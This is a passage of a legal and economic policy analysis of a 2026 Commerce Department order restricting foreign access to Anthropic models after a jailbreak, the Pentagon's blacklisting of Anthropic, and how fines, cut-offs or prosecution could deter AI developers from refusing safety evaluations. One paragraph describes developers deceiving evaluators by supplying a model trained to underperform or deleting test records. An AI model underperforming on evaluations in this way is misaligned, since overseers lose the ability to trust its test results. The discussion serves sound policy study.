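Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators expanded early access to the future models that matter most for national security, along with the safeguards on them. It will assign technical staff to work beside the evaluators, set aside compute for government testing, and report significant jailbreaks quickly. No federal law entitled the government to demand this access. It is unclear how much the shutdown contributed to these promises, because Anthropic had already been working with government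 testers for nearly two years.

The procedure required much less of the government than section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would have. Under that bill, Commerce would have had to argue that the jailbreak threatened a catastrophe and, even in a provisional order, describe the danger and state what would end the restriction. Anthropic says the letter it received contained no specific details of the concern.

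Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, BIS, defended the process before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. That answer is puzzling, because CAISI belongs to the same department whose agencies had reportedly approved Fable just before its release. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to sign off on the order.

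Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* had suggested in June that, as a remedy, the Commerce Department could publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would end the restriction, and whether other models were likely to face the same treatment. This would have taken the government little effort, and competitors could have checked their own models against the published information.

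### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick issued the order under the Export Administration Regulations, the rules BIS enforces on what American companies may send abroad. He used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security, but no earlier letter had cut off every foreign national.

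Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis. But the regulation concerns a short list of countries, while the order applied equally to people from other countries, such as Canada.

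Both grounds also depend on the assumption that letting someone use a model is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The dispute is over what counts as a release, since an API customer only sends and receives text while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought the government's case at least plausible. In Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, he separates three things the government might have meant to control:

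- The weights fit export law best, but a control on them would reach only Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people needed to fix the jailbreak.
- Some of the model's answers might qualify as well, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those include tools for cyberattacks.
- Access to the running model is the most doubtful, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

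A ban on all foreign access would then make sense only as a precaution, based on the belief that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether they were.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay that appeared after Bloomberg published the letter, is more sceptical. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the models themselves and did not mention particular answers, which undercuts Rozenshtein's second theory. BIS had also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not release it. Commerce might reply that access allows distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay answers with an analogy to software. Programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule does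 not cover finished programs. If the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make access to a program a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

The department's own record also counts against it. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would give BIS this kind of authority. Legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists, so the bill does not prove that BIS lacks the authority. On balance, though, the sceptics have the stronger argument about access. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", and also raised free-speech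 problems, since courts have treated published code as protected speech.

No court has decided the question. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It dropped the case in early July because the government had already withdrawn the controls, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). Anthropic negotiated and publicly thanked the administration for its work on a solution. A developer losing sales every day has good reason to settle before a judge rules, so a government can keep using a doubtful power without ever having to defend it in court.

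### The Pentagon's blacklist

Many critics saw the order as a continuation of an earlier dispute over military use of Claude. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, but it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed all lawful uses. On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. In March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk, which had never happened to an American company before. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from the department's systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

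Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation. The statute behind it covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found that a supplier openly enforcing its contract terms had done neither. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she also found unconstitutional retaliation and wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check" to punish critics.

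On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second statute also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to decline certain tasks, however good its motives. The majority attributed the designation to the failed contract talks and saw no causal connection to the company's public advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the statute as requiring hostile or deceptive conduct, and warned that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforces terms officials dislike.

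Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon's ban remains in force under the second statute.

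Several facts suggested a connection between the blacklist and the June order. Commerce did not restrict OpenAI's models, although they had shown comparable abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order on social media, writing that every day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. Sacks had accused Anthropic the previous October of using fear to win favourable regulation. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, called the order a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI, though he also blamed Anthropic for inviting controls.

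A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated, and some evidence supports this. Officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign telecommunications company with suspected Chinese ties had access to Mythos. Anthropic says it revoked that access as soon as the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency controls even before Fable's launch. Within two weeks of the order, the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its own new model, though it did not send a letter threatening penalties.

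Judge Lin's finding of retaliation concerns the Pentagon's designation, so it does not prove that Commerce had the same motive. But Commerce had published no standard for when a jailbreak justifies a shutdown, so nobody outside the government could check whether officials would have treated a competitor the same way. A sanction for refusing evaluation would raise the same suspicion of retaliation unless the government applied a written rule to every developer.

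### The power Anthropic had asked for

Two days before the order, Amodei had called for the government to have more power over companies like his. In Anthropic's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed mandatory testing by qualified outsiders for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wanted the government to be able to use the results to "block or deter" the release of a model that presents unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

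Anthropic repeated the request on the night of the shutdown. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and said the order met none of those conditions. At the end of June it added that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers. Anthropic has an interest in this position, since a regulator that must follow published criteria is less likely to single it out. Critics have long suspected the company of favouring strict rules to protect its lead.

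The blocking power Amodei described would apply to a model that had failed an assessment. If Larkfield refused to let the assessor in, there would be no finding to act on, so Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing would need a separate penalty for refusal.

Kessler came closer to threatening a sanction for refusing evaluation in his July testimony. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, given that the testing framework is voluntary. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers had now seen that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread when a company skips testing. This amounts to a warning that a developer could lose its market by declining a voluntary evaluation. The June shutdown is a poor guide to how that would work, because Anthropic had already given the evaluators access. BIS would also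 face a new legal problem. The regulation Lutnick cited requires a risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain the item. In June, officials could at least point to a documented jailbreak as evidence of that risk, but a developer's refusal to be tested would not provide comparable evidence.

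## Whether a cut-off deters better than fines or prosecution

A warning like Kessler's changes a developer's behaviour only if refusing an evaluation would leave it worse off than taking part. Economists usually study such choices with the model in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), in which people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from their other options. For someone indifferent to risk, a sanction deters when its size, multiplied by the probability of suffering it, exceeds the gain from the offence. A $1 million fine that such offenders have a 10% chance of paying deters offences worth less than $100,000 to them.

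### What a developer gains by refusing

A developer that refuses an evaluation avoids the cost of taking part and the risk of a bad result. Call the cost of taking part c, the chance of failing r, and the cost of failing F, which includes repairs, delay and lost sales. If S is the sanction the developer expects for refusing, it does better to refuse when

rF + c > S

Suppose Larkfield thinks Wren has a 30% chance of failing, that failure would cost $2 billion, and that taking part would cost $10 million. Refusing then saves Larkfield an expected $610 million (0.3 × $2 billion + $10 million). A fine of $1 million a day would take 610 days to match that.

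Few models stay at the frontier for 610 days. Anthropic launched a successor to Mythos 5 within about three months. If Larkfield replaced Wren after six months, it would have paid about $180 million in fines and still be $430 million better off. It might face a new fine for refusing to have Wren's successor tested, but it would also save money again by refusing.

The gain from refusing depends heavily on r, the developer's estimate of its chance of failing. A developer that sees a 5% chance saves $110 million by refusing, while one that sees a 90% chance saves $1.81 billion. A fixed fine therefore has the least effect on the developers whose models most need testing. If the sanction is heavy enough that confident developers accept testing, a developer that still refuses probably expects to fail. It may instead have an unusually high c, the cost of being tested, perhaps because it fears a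 leak of its model's weights. Testing on the developer's own servers lowers c, so any remaining refusal is more likely to mean that the developer expects to fail.

The government also influences F. If failing an evaluation usually led to a month of repairs, F might be $500 million instead of $2 billion, and Larkfield would save only $160 million by refusing. The June shutdown probably raised developers' estimates of F, because it hit a company that had cooperated with testers. Clear limits on what happens after a bad result would therefore reduce the need for harsh sanctions, though F must stay high enough to keep dangerous models off the market.

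### Fines beside current revenues

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $109 million a day, and Anthropic's was about $17 billion, or roughly $185 million a day (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). The figures are not quite comparable because Anthropic counts the full value of some sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales (Financial Express, *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, 2026).

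Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that denied its assessor access would pay at most $1 million per violation per day. Anthropic earns that in about eight minutes. OpenAI recently raised $11 billion in the first part of a funding round, enough to pay the fine for 30 years. The government might argue that each document or system the developer withholds is a separate violation, so that withholding 20 items would cost up to $20 million a day. The bill's wording allows this reading, but a developer would certainly contest it.

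Fixed fines also lose their force quickly because AI developers' revenue is growing so fast. A fine of $1 million a day would have taken nearly all of Anthropic's revenue in 2024, about 8% in 2025 and about 0.5% in the third quarter of 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. If revenue keeps growing at anything like that rate, a fine that sounds severe when sponsors introduce a bill will be minor by the time the law takes effect.

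The EU AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, so the cap lags behind a company's growth. In 2026 the maximum for Anthropic would be about $138 million, or 18 hours of revenue at its third-quarter rate. In 2027 it would be at least $1 billion. A $1 billion fine would outweigh Larkfield's $610 million gain if Larkfield thought it had more than a 61% chance of paying it.

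A suspension adjusts without any such formula. To set the right fine, officials have to estimate F, which the developer knows much better than they do. But suppose a model that fails stays off the market until its developer has repaired it, and a model whose developer refuses testing stays off for about as long. Refusing then costs about as much as failing. If q is the probability that the government really imposes the suspension, S is qF, and the developer refuses when

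r + c/F > q

For Larkfield, c/F is only 0.005. If suspension is certain, Larkfield gains by refusing the evaluation only if it is almost certain to fail it. If the chance of suspension is 50%, Larkfield gains by refusing only if its chance of failing is above about 50%. Officials don't need to know what Wren is worth, and legislators don't need to amend the law when Larkfield's revenue triples.

### The case for simply raising the fine

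A larger fine could close much of this gap, and Becker's model gives a good reason to try one first. A fine transfers money from the offender to the public, so society loses almost nothing beyond the cost of collecting it. Imprisonment harms the offender, and taxpayers must also pay for guards and buildings. A cut-off likewise burdens others, here the hospitals that use Wren. A daily fine of 10% of revenue would cost Anthropic about $18 million without interrupting anyone's work.

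A fine of 10% of revenue might well be enough to deter a developer with large revenues and assets within the government's reach. It would work less well on a new company with a powerful model and plenty of investors' money but few sales, because the fine would be small. A foreign developer might never pay. Even a rich domestic one could spend years appealing while it went on selling a model that nobody outside the company had tested. A cut-off is most useful where the government can't collect a fine, or where the continued sale of the untested model is the main worry.

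### Which threats a developer would believe

So far the calculation has mostly assumed that the government carries out its threats. Officials would probably impose a routine fine without much hesitation, but they would think hard before switching off a service that thousands of businesses use. The following table compares three sanctions against Larkfield, using illustrative costs and probabilities.

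| Sanction | Cost per day if used | Probability of use | Expected cost per day | Days to match a gain of $610 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $1 million | 0.9 | $0.9 million | 678 |
| Total cut-off | $100 million | 0.02 | $2 million | 305 |
| Partial cut-off | $20 million | 0.5 | $10 million | 61 |

The partial cut-off deters best here, although it costs Larkfield only a fifth as much per day as the total one. The total cut-off would deter more only if the chance of its being imposed were above 10%. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the nearest evidence comes from other fields, such as licence suspensions for drivers who refuse a breath test.

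A cut-off could cost the largest developers $100 million a day in lost revenue. Usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At that share, they came to about $146 million a day in the third quarter. Anthropic also had about $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, falling due in the 12 months from the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Some of these agreements require payment even for capacity the company doesn't use, so stopping sales would save it less than it would save most companies. A long suspension of all its models could therefore threaten its survival. Officials and the company would both know this, and the company could reasonably bet that officials would never impose one.

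Larkfield has put its refusal in writing, so unlike a burglar, it cannot hope to go undetected. Its punishment is uncertain only because officials might back down or a court might overturn their order. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can save money on police and courts by catching few of them and punishing those few very heavily. This argument for rare but severe punishment is weaker here, because the government already knows every offender and so has little to save.

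Expected costs also leave out attitudes to risk. A 2% chance of losing $100 million and a certain loss of $2 million have the same expected cost, but a cautious company would fear the first more and a risk-seeking one would fear it less. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in which offenders generally responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment, which suggests a taste for risk. Companies may respond differently. A developer with huge bills to pay might be very worried by even a small chance of a total cut-off, while one that believed it was about to overtake its rivals might accept the risk. Attitudes to risk could therefore change how the total cut-off and the fine rank in the table, though the partial cut-off has a larger lead.

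### A ladder of sanctions

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) observes that agencies often have only one effective power, to suspend or withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is so drastic that an agency can do it only for the most extraordinary offences. Broadcasters know this, so the threat has little effect on their everyday behaviour, and a very strict law can lead to very weak enforcement.

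*Responsive Regulation*, by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposes a pyramid of sanctions, widest at the bottom because regulators should use the milder ones far more often. Its example rises from persuasion through a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution and temporary suspension of a licence to permanent loss of the licence. Ayres and Braithwaite offer this order as an illustration and expect it to vary between industries. Still, they place suspension above prosecution, which undermines the idea that a cut-off is a mild alternative to criminal law. For a company, a few weeks without customers can easily be worse than a conviction and a fine.

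For Larkfield, the ladder could begin with the written decision requiring access, followed by a warning with a date and then a daily fine set as a share of revenue. If Larkfield still refused, the authority could close Wren to new customers or cap the training of its successor, and only then suspend the API for everyone. Each step is believable because it goes only a little further than the last.

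The American bills lack most of these steps. The FRONTIER Act has no sanction between a modest fine with an injunction and a suspension for imminent catastrophe. It also bans large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current registration statement, but the penalty is $10,000 a day, which Anthropic earns in about five seconds, so the ban has almost no force.

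Escalation also removes the reward for stalling, because the penalty rises while the company waits. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Langbein and Kerwin showing that a company may gain by holding out even when complying would cost less than the eventual penalty, since it postpones its costs and may win concessions in the meantime. But escalating takes time, and five 30-day steps would take up most of the six months in which Wren is a leading product. Steps of a week or two would suit AI better, and the authority should be able to skip some if a developer has refused before.

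Ayres and Braithwaite describe a survey of 96 Australian regulators in which one group had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or revoking broadcasting licences, but hardly ever used them. They suggest that a severe last resort lets regulators rely on persuasion, because companies would rather settle early. The survey couldn't show that these agencies got better results, and the agencies may have rarely used their powers because they were reluctant to confront powerful industries.

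If officials rarely suspend developers for refusing evaluations, the first suspension also has to hold up in court, or other developers will take the next threat less seriously. The authority would do well to start with a clear case, in which the developer has refused in writing, has a legal duty to give access and can't blame another government for the refusal.

A developer suspended for refusing an evaluation can also end the suspension by allowing it. Ayres and Braithwaite favour short, painful sanctions followed by a return to normal terms, so that the company has a reason to cooperate. Larkfield could go back on sale once its testers had the access they asked for, whereas prosecutors can't lift a conviction in the same way.

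### What prosecution adds

A company pays a fine with its shareholders' money, so the executive who decided to refuse may lose nothing, but an executive sentenced to prison has to serve the sentence personally. Personal liability also changes arguments inside the company. Ayres and Braithwaite report that safety directors at coal mines would take an inspector aside and ask him to insist on repairs that head office had called too expensive. Larkfield's head of safety would find it easier to persuade the board to accept an evaluation if its members could go to prison for refusing.

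Conviction also carries a stigma that a civil penalty lacks. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while a suspension order needs less evidence. The higher standard makes prosecution harder to use against a company that officials merely dislike, which is a concern after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

The same protections make prosecution slow and uncertain. If the offence requires intent, Larkfield's lawyers will produce emails in which staff worried about leaks and concluded that a week of ordinary API access was enough. A prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that these worries were a pretext. By the time the appeals ended, Wren might be several generations old. A civil fine avoids most of the delay and the difficulty of proving intent.

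### Arthur Andersen

The standard warning about prosecuting companies is Arthur Andersen, once one of America's largest accounting firms. Its client Enron, an energy company, collapsed in 2001 in an accounting scandal. Brickey (2003), in *Andersen's Fall from Grace*, recounts that the Justice Department investigated Andersen for destroying documents related to Enron and, when plea negotiations failed, charged the firm with one count of obstruction of justice. Prosecutors repeatedly offered a deferred prosecution agreement, which would have required no guilty plea, but Andersen refused and demanded that the department clear it of wrongdoing. A jury convicted the firm. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had collapsed, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*.

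Arthur Andersen had other serious problems, but *Indicting Corporations Revisited*, an article on the case, finds a clear causal link between the firm's conviction and its collapse. The conviction left Andersen unable to audit public companies, and an accounting firm of its kind could not survive without that work. Prosecutors charged only one individual, the partner who led the Enron team, and never argued at trial that the management as a whole was corrupt. Many employees who had nothing to do with Enron still lost their jobs.

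Andersen is therefore as much a warning about cut-offs as about prosecutions. The firm lost its clients because of the conviction, and winning its appeal did not bring them back. A developer that wins in court after a year's suspension could be in much the same position. By contrast, the law professor Samuel Buell, quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter, takes from the case that the damage to a convicted company's reputation is powerful and "cannot be controlled". Officials can control a suspension more easily, since they can limit it to new customers or end it the same day, but they can't prevent customers from leaving for good.

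Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, studied corporate convictions from 2001 to 2010 and found no publicly traded company that had failed because of one. He concludes that the Justice Department should prosecute more companies instead of settling. This is good evidence that Andersen's collapse was unusual, but Andersen was a partnership, so his finding about publicly traded companies does not cover it. The department had also settled with many large companies, so those it did prosecute may have been the ones it expected to survive. A conviction seems most likely to destroy a company when it removes a permission the business needs to operate. An AI law that automatically took away a convicted developer's right to sell models would recreate that danger.

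### The criminal law behind a civil order

Lawmakers can make it a crime to withhold information, or only to defy an order issued afterwards. Britain's Online Safety Act makes withholding itself a crime. Ofcom can send a company an information notice, which may include a demand to watch a test of the company's algorithms remotely. A company that doesn't comply commits an offence, unless it couldn't reasonably have met the deadline and has since done all it reasonably could. Ofcom can also require the company to name a responsible senior manager, who commits an offence by failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent the company's offence. The most serious information offences, such as knowingly giving false answers, carry up to two years in prison. Yet when 4chan ignored its requests, Ofcom imposed a civil fine. A regulator may prefer this quicker route even when the law provides an offence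 designed for the purpose.

The criminal offence in the FRONTIER Act, a US House of Representatives bill, applies only once an emergency order is in place. Anyone who wilfully violates the order, or wilfully directs or induces someone else to violate it, faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That fine is a tenth of the maximum civil penalty for breaking the same order, so the offence matters mainly for the prison term. It would cover an executive who told engineers to keep Wren running in violation of an order.

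The same sequence would work well for refusal. The authority would suspend Wren through a civil order, and only defying that order would be a crime. Prosecutors would have to show that the order existed, that the executive knew about it and that he deliberately disobeyed it. They would not have to settle whether Larkfield's fear of leaks was sincere.

The FRONTIER Act may make this too easy. It bars anyone from challenging the validity of a final order in an enforcement case, so an executive on trial could not argue that the Commerce Department had been wrong to issue it. The developer would have to challenge the order separately, and an executive could go to prison for defying an order that another court later set aside. That would be a worse outcome than Andersen's because a person would have served the sentence. A refusal law should at least let a judge review the order before any criminal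 trial begins.

Whether a civil cut-off needs criminal law behind it depends partly on who can carry it out. If a developer that rents its computing ignores the order, its cloud company can disconnect the machines without anyone being prosecuted. A developer that owns its data centres can keep its model running and treat even a heavy fine as a business expense. Prison may be the only threat that its executives take personally. Criminal procedure may still apply to a suspension that the law calls civil, since courts sometimes treat a severe enough civil sanction as a criminal one.

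Deception needs criminal penalties even more than defiance does. A developer that faces a harsh sanction for refusing can pretend to cooperate, for example by giving the testers a version of the model trained to do badly or by deleting the records of its own tests. Because deception is harder to detect than refusal, by Becker's reasoning it needs a larger penalty to deter it equally. If the authority punishes 90% of refusals but only 20% of deceptions, a $1 million fine for either has an expected cost of $900,000 for refusing and $200,000 for deceiving.

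The FRONTIER Act sets the same $1 million maximum penalty for denying an assessor access and for a material misrepresentation in the report the developer must file after an assessment. Lying in that report is riskier than denying access because general federal law already makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a government agency. That law may not cover a developer that deceives a private assessor. If Congress adds a cut-off for refusal, it should also make it a crime to deceive an evaluator or destroy evidence, with a maximum penalty well above the one for refusing openly.

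## What happens in other industries when a firm refuses inspection

Governments have long taken valuable permissions away from drivers and companies that refuse tests or inspections. American states suspend the licences of drivers who refuse a breath test. The US government blocks medicines from foreign factories that turn inspectors away, and Congress has threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges because regulators could not inspect their auditors. The telecoms company ZTE's loss of American suppliers in 2018 is a useful precedent for compute withdrawal, although ZTE had not refused an inspection.

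### Drivers who refuse a breath test

A breath test works only if the driver blows into a machine for several seconds. New York passed the first "implied consent" law in 1953, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016). Under such a law, anyone who drives on public roads agrees in advance to take a test if the police arrest them for drunk driving. All 50 states now have one, and the standard penalty for refusing is losing the licence for a time.

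The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this penalty in *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979). Massachusetts police arrested Donald Montrym after a collision in May 1976, reporting that he smelled of alcohol and slurred his speech. He refused a breath test, then talked to a lawyer and asked to take it about 20 minutes later, but the police declined. A state court dismissed the drunk-driving charge, apparently because the police had turned down his request. The registrar of motor vehicles still suspended his licence for 90 days, as the law required once the police had reported a refusal.

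Montrym argued that the state owed him a hearing before it took his licence. The court ruled five to four that a prompt hearing afterwards was enough. A suspended driver could walk into the registrar's office and ask for one immediately. The hearing covered only whether the police had reasonable grounds to believe he was driving drunk, whether they had arrested him, and whether he had refused the test. The majority thought police officers would rarely get these facts wrong. It also feared that if hearings came first, drivers would refuse the test and demand a hearing just to delay the suspension.

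Larkfield could borrow its main objection from Justice Potter Stewart's dissent. He wrote that the suspension was a response to "noncooperation with the police, not drunken driving". The state had not claimed to be removing a dangerous driver in an emergency, so it had time to hear the driver first. Stewart's argument is stronger for AI because two officers can witness a driver saying no, whereas deciding whether Larkfield refused may mean reading weeks of letters about safeguards and test records. That favours a hearing before the suspension, as long as the hearing has a short deadline.

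Montrym's change of mind did not help him because alcohol leaves the blood, so police need to measure it as early as possible. A stored model doesn't change. If Larkfield gave in after a month, an evaluator could test the same version of Wren and learn just as much about it, so there would be little reason to make Larkfield serve out a fixed term.

*Birchfield* dealt with states that had gone further and made refusal a crime. The court ruled that a state may prosecute a driver for refusing a breath test after a lawful arrest, but generally not for refusing a blood test when the police have no warrant. It reasoned that a blood test intrudes on privacy much more than a breath test does, and is seldom necessary because a breath test will usually do. The drivers had not challenged civil penalties for refusal, and the court left those alone.

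A legislature could apply the same reasoning to AI by matching the penalty to the intrusiveness of the test. Prosecuting a developer for refusing a test on its own servers would be easier to justify than prosecuting one for refusing to hand over its weights, which a thief could copy. The analogy is loose, though, because courts don't treat inspections of businesses like searches of people's bodies.

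### What suspension did to drunk driving

Some US states suspend a driver's licence through an administrative office soon after a drink-driving arrest, and some have made courts suspend it after a conviction. *Effects of drivers' license suspension policies on alcohol-related crash involvement* (Wagenaar and Maldonado-Molina, 2007) compared the two policies using fatal crashes in 46 states from 1976 to 2002. The researchers modelled monthly figures for each state, allowing for other drink-driving measures, and then combined the results. Suspension before conviction reduced involvement in alcohol-related fatal crashes by 5%, which they estimate saves at least 800 lives a year. Suspension after conviction had no discernible effect.

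They conclude that the speed of a punishment matters more than its severity. But certainty may also explain part of the effect, because an administrative suspension doesn't depend on a prosecutor or a jury. Voas, Tippetts and Taylor (1998), in *Impact of Ohio Administrative License Suspension*, studied 45,788 convicted drivers and found that Ohio's law had made suspensions earlier and more certain. Under the law, drivers had fewer crashes and drunk-driving convictions in the two years after their arrest.

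Later evidence is less consistent. *What determines the success of states in reducing alcohol related crash fatalities* (Hosseinichimeh, Williams and colleagues, 2022) examined all 50 states from 1985 to 2019. It found a significant benefit from lowering the legal alcohol limit to 0.08% but reported none from administrative suspension. It used a different measure, the ratio of drinking to sober drivers in fatal crashes, and one method could detect an effect of around 5% while another missed it. County Health Rankings' research review, *Administrative license suspension/revocation laws*, still rates the evidence that these laws reduce crashes as strong.

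British Columbia, Canada, provides the closest test of replacing prosecution with a civil sanction. In September 2010 it began letting police punish most drunk drivers on the spot. A driver who tested over the criminal limit on a handheld device lost their licence for 90 days and their car for 30, but usually avoided a criminal charge. Under the old procedure, police had spent almost three hours on each charge, plus four hours in court if the case went to trial. Criminal charges fell from 9,079 in the year before the change to 2,890 in the year after it.

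*The impact on alcohol-related collisions of the partial decriminalization of impaired driving* (Macdonald, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) compared the two years after the change with almost 15 years before it. Among collisions involving alcohol, fatal ones fell by 40.4%, those causing injury by 23.4% and those causing only property damage by 19.5%. Collisions without alcohol didn't change significantly, so safer roads or cars are less likely to explain the results.

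The fatal-collision figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0% to 63.8%. At the same time, the province also raised penalties for drivers with lower blood alcohol levels, freed police to catch more people and advertised the new rules heavily, and newspaper coverage of drunk driving rose by a third in the first year. Macdonald and colleagues measured the effect of the whole package, so nobody can tell how much came from taking cases out of the criminal courts. Still, dropping most prosecutions didn't lead to more drunk driving.

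The quicker procedure had drawbacks. Press reports said that as many as 100 of the handheld devices were wrongly calibrated. In November 2011 a court struck down the part of the law that covered drivers over the criminal limit, because they had no meaningful way to challenge the result. The province had to suspend that part until it introduced amendments in June 2012. The B.C. Civil Liberties Association (2014), which had argued that the 90-day bans violated the presumption of innocence, reports that the appeal court later upheld them against six drivers who had failed or refused the test. An AI authority that offered too little review could likewise lose its power to suspend when it needed it.

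### Why drivers still refuse

These studies measure whether suspensions reduce drunk driving, but a government that suspends Wren mainly wants Larkfield to take the test. The evidence from drivers is less encouraging on that point. *Breath Test Refusal Rates in the United States* (Namuswe, Coleman and Berning, 2014) found that an average of 24% of drivers refused the test in 2011 across the states with usable data, up from 19% in 1987. The rate was 4% in California and 82% in Florida.

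Florida suspends a driver's licence for a year for a first refusal and for 18 months for a later one. But a failed test gives prosecutors evidence for a criminal conviction, so a drunk driver may still do better by refusing. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, found in 2005 that repeat offenders lost less by refusing than by failing in all five states it examined closely. State officials told Namuswe and colleagues that refusal rates would stay high wherever this was true, and recommended suspending licences for at least as long for refusing as for failing. Larkfield faced the same calculation when a failed evaluation would cost it $2 billion.

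Criminal penalties may reduce refusals. In Minnesota, 24% of drivers asked to take an alcohol test refused in 1988, the year before a law made refusal a crime. By 2011 the rate was about half that, although the average across states had risen. The U.S. Supreme Court said the law may partly explain the fall. The Florida Legislature's *Trenton's Law* (2025) makes even a first refusal a misdemeanour, in addition to the licence suspension. Before that, only repeat refusals were crimes. According to the Florida Senate, no lawmaker voted against it.

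Part of the gap between Florida and California could come from record-keeping, because many states don't record every test they request and some estimate the number from convictions. Florida's rate also doubled between 2005 and 2011, a suspiciously large jump given that its drivers faced much the same choice throughout.

Drunk driving is an imperfect comparison for AI because American police may demand a test only when they have reason to think a driver is drunk, whereas Larkfield has given nobody a particular reason to suspect Wren. Prosecutors can also use a driver's refusal as evidence of drinking. Larkfield's refusal would be weaker evidence, because a breath test takes a few minutes and reveals nothing valuable, while an evaluation takes weeks and could expose trade secrets.

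The tests also differ in what a bad result means. A breath test gives a number that can be compared with a legal limit. Most of the abilities an AI evaluation measures have no such limit, so a developer can't predict the consequences of a bad result and may refuse out of caution. Suspending a licence also mostly hurts the driver, whereas closing Wren's API would hurt thousands of business customers. But NHTSA notes that some suspended drivers go on driving, and Larkfield's own staff could likewise go on using Wren after its API closed.

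### Medicines from factories that turn inspectors away

A drug company whose product may be good is a closer match to Larkfield. Since 2012, US law has treated a medicine as adulterated, and therefore illegal to sell, if the owner or operator of the factory delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, doesn't have to find anything wrong with the medicine itself.

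The FDA has published guidance on what counts, with examples that translate easily to AI:

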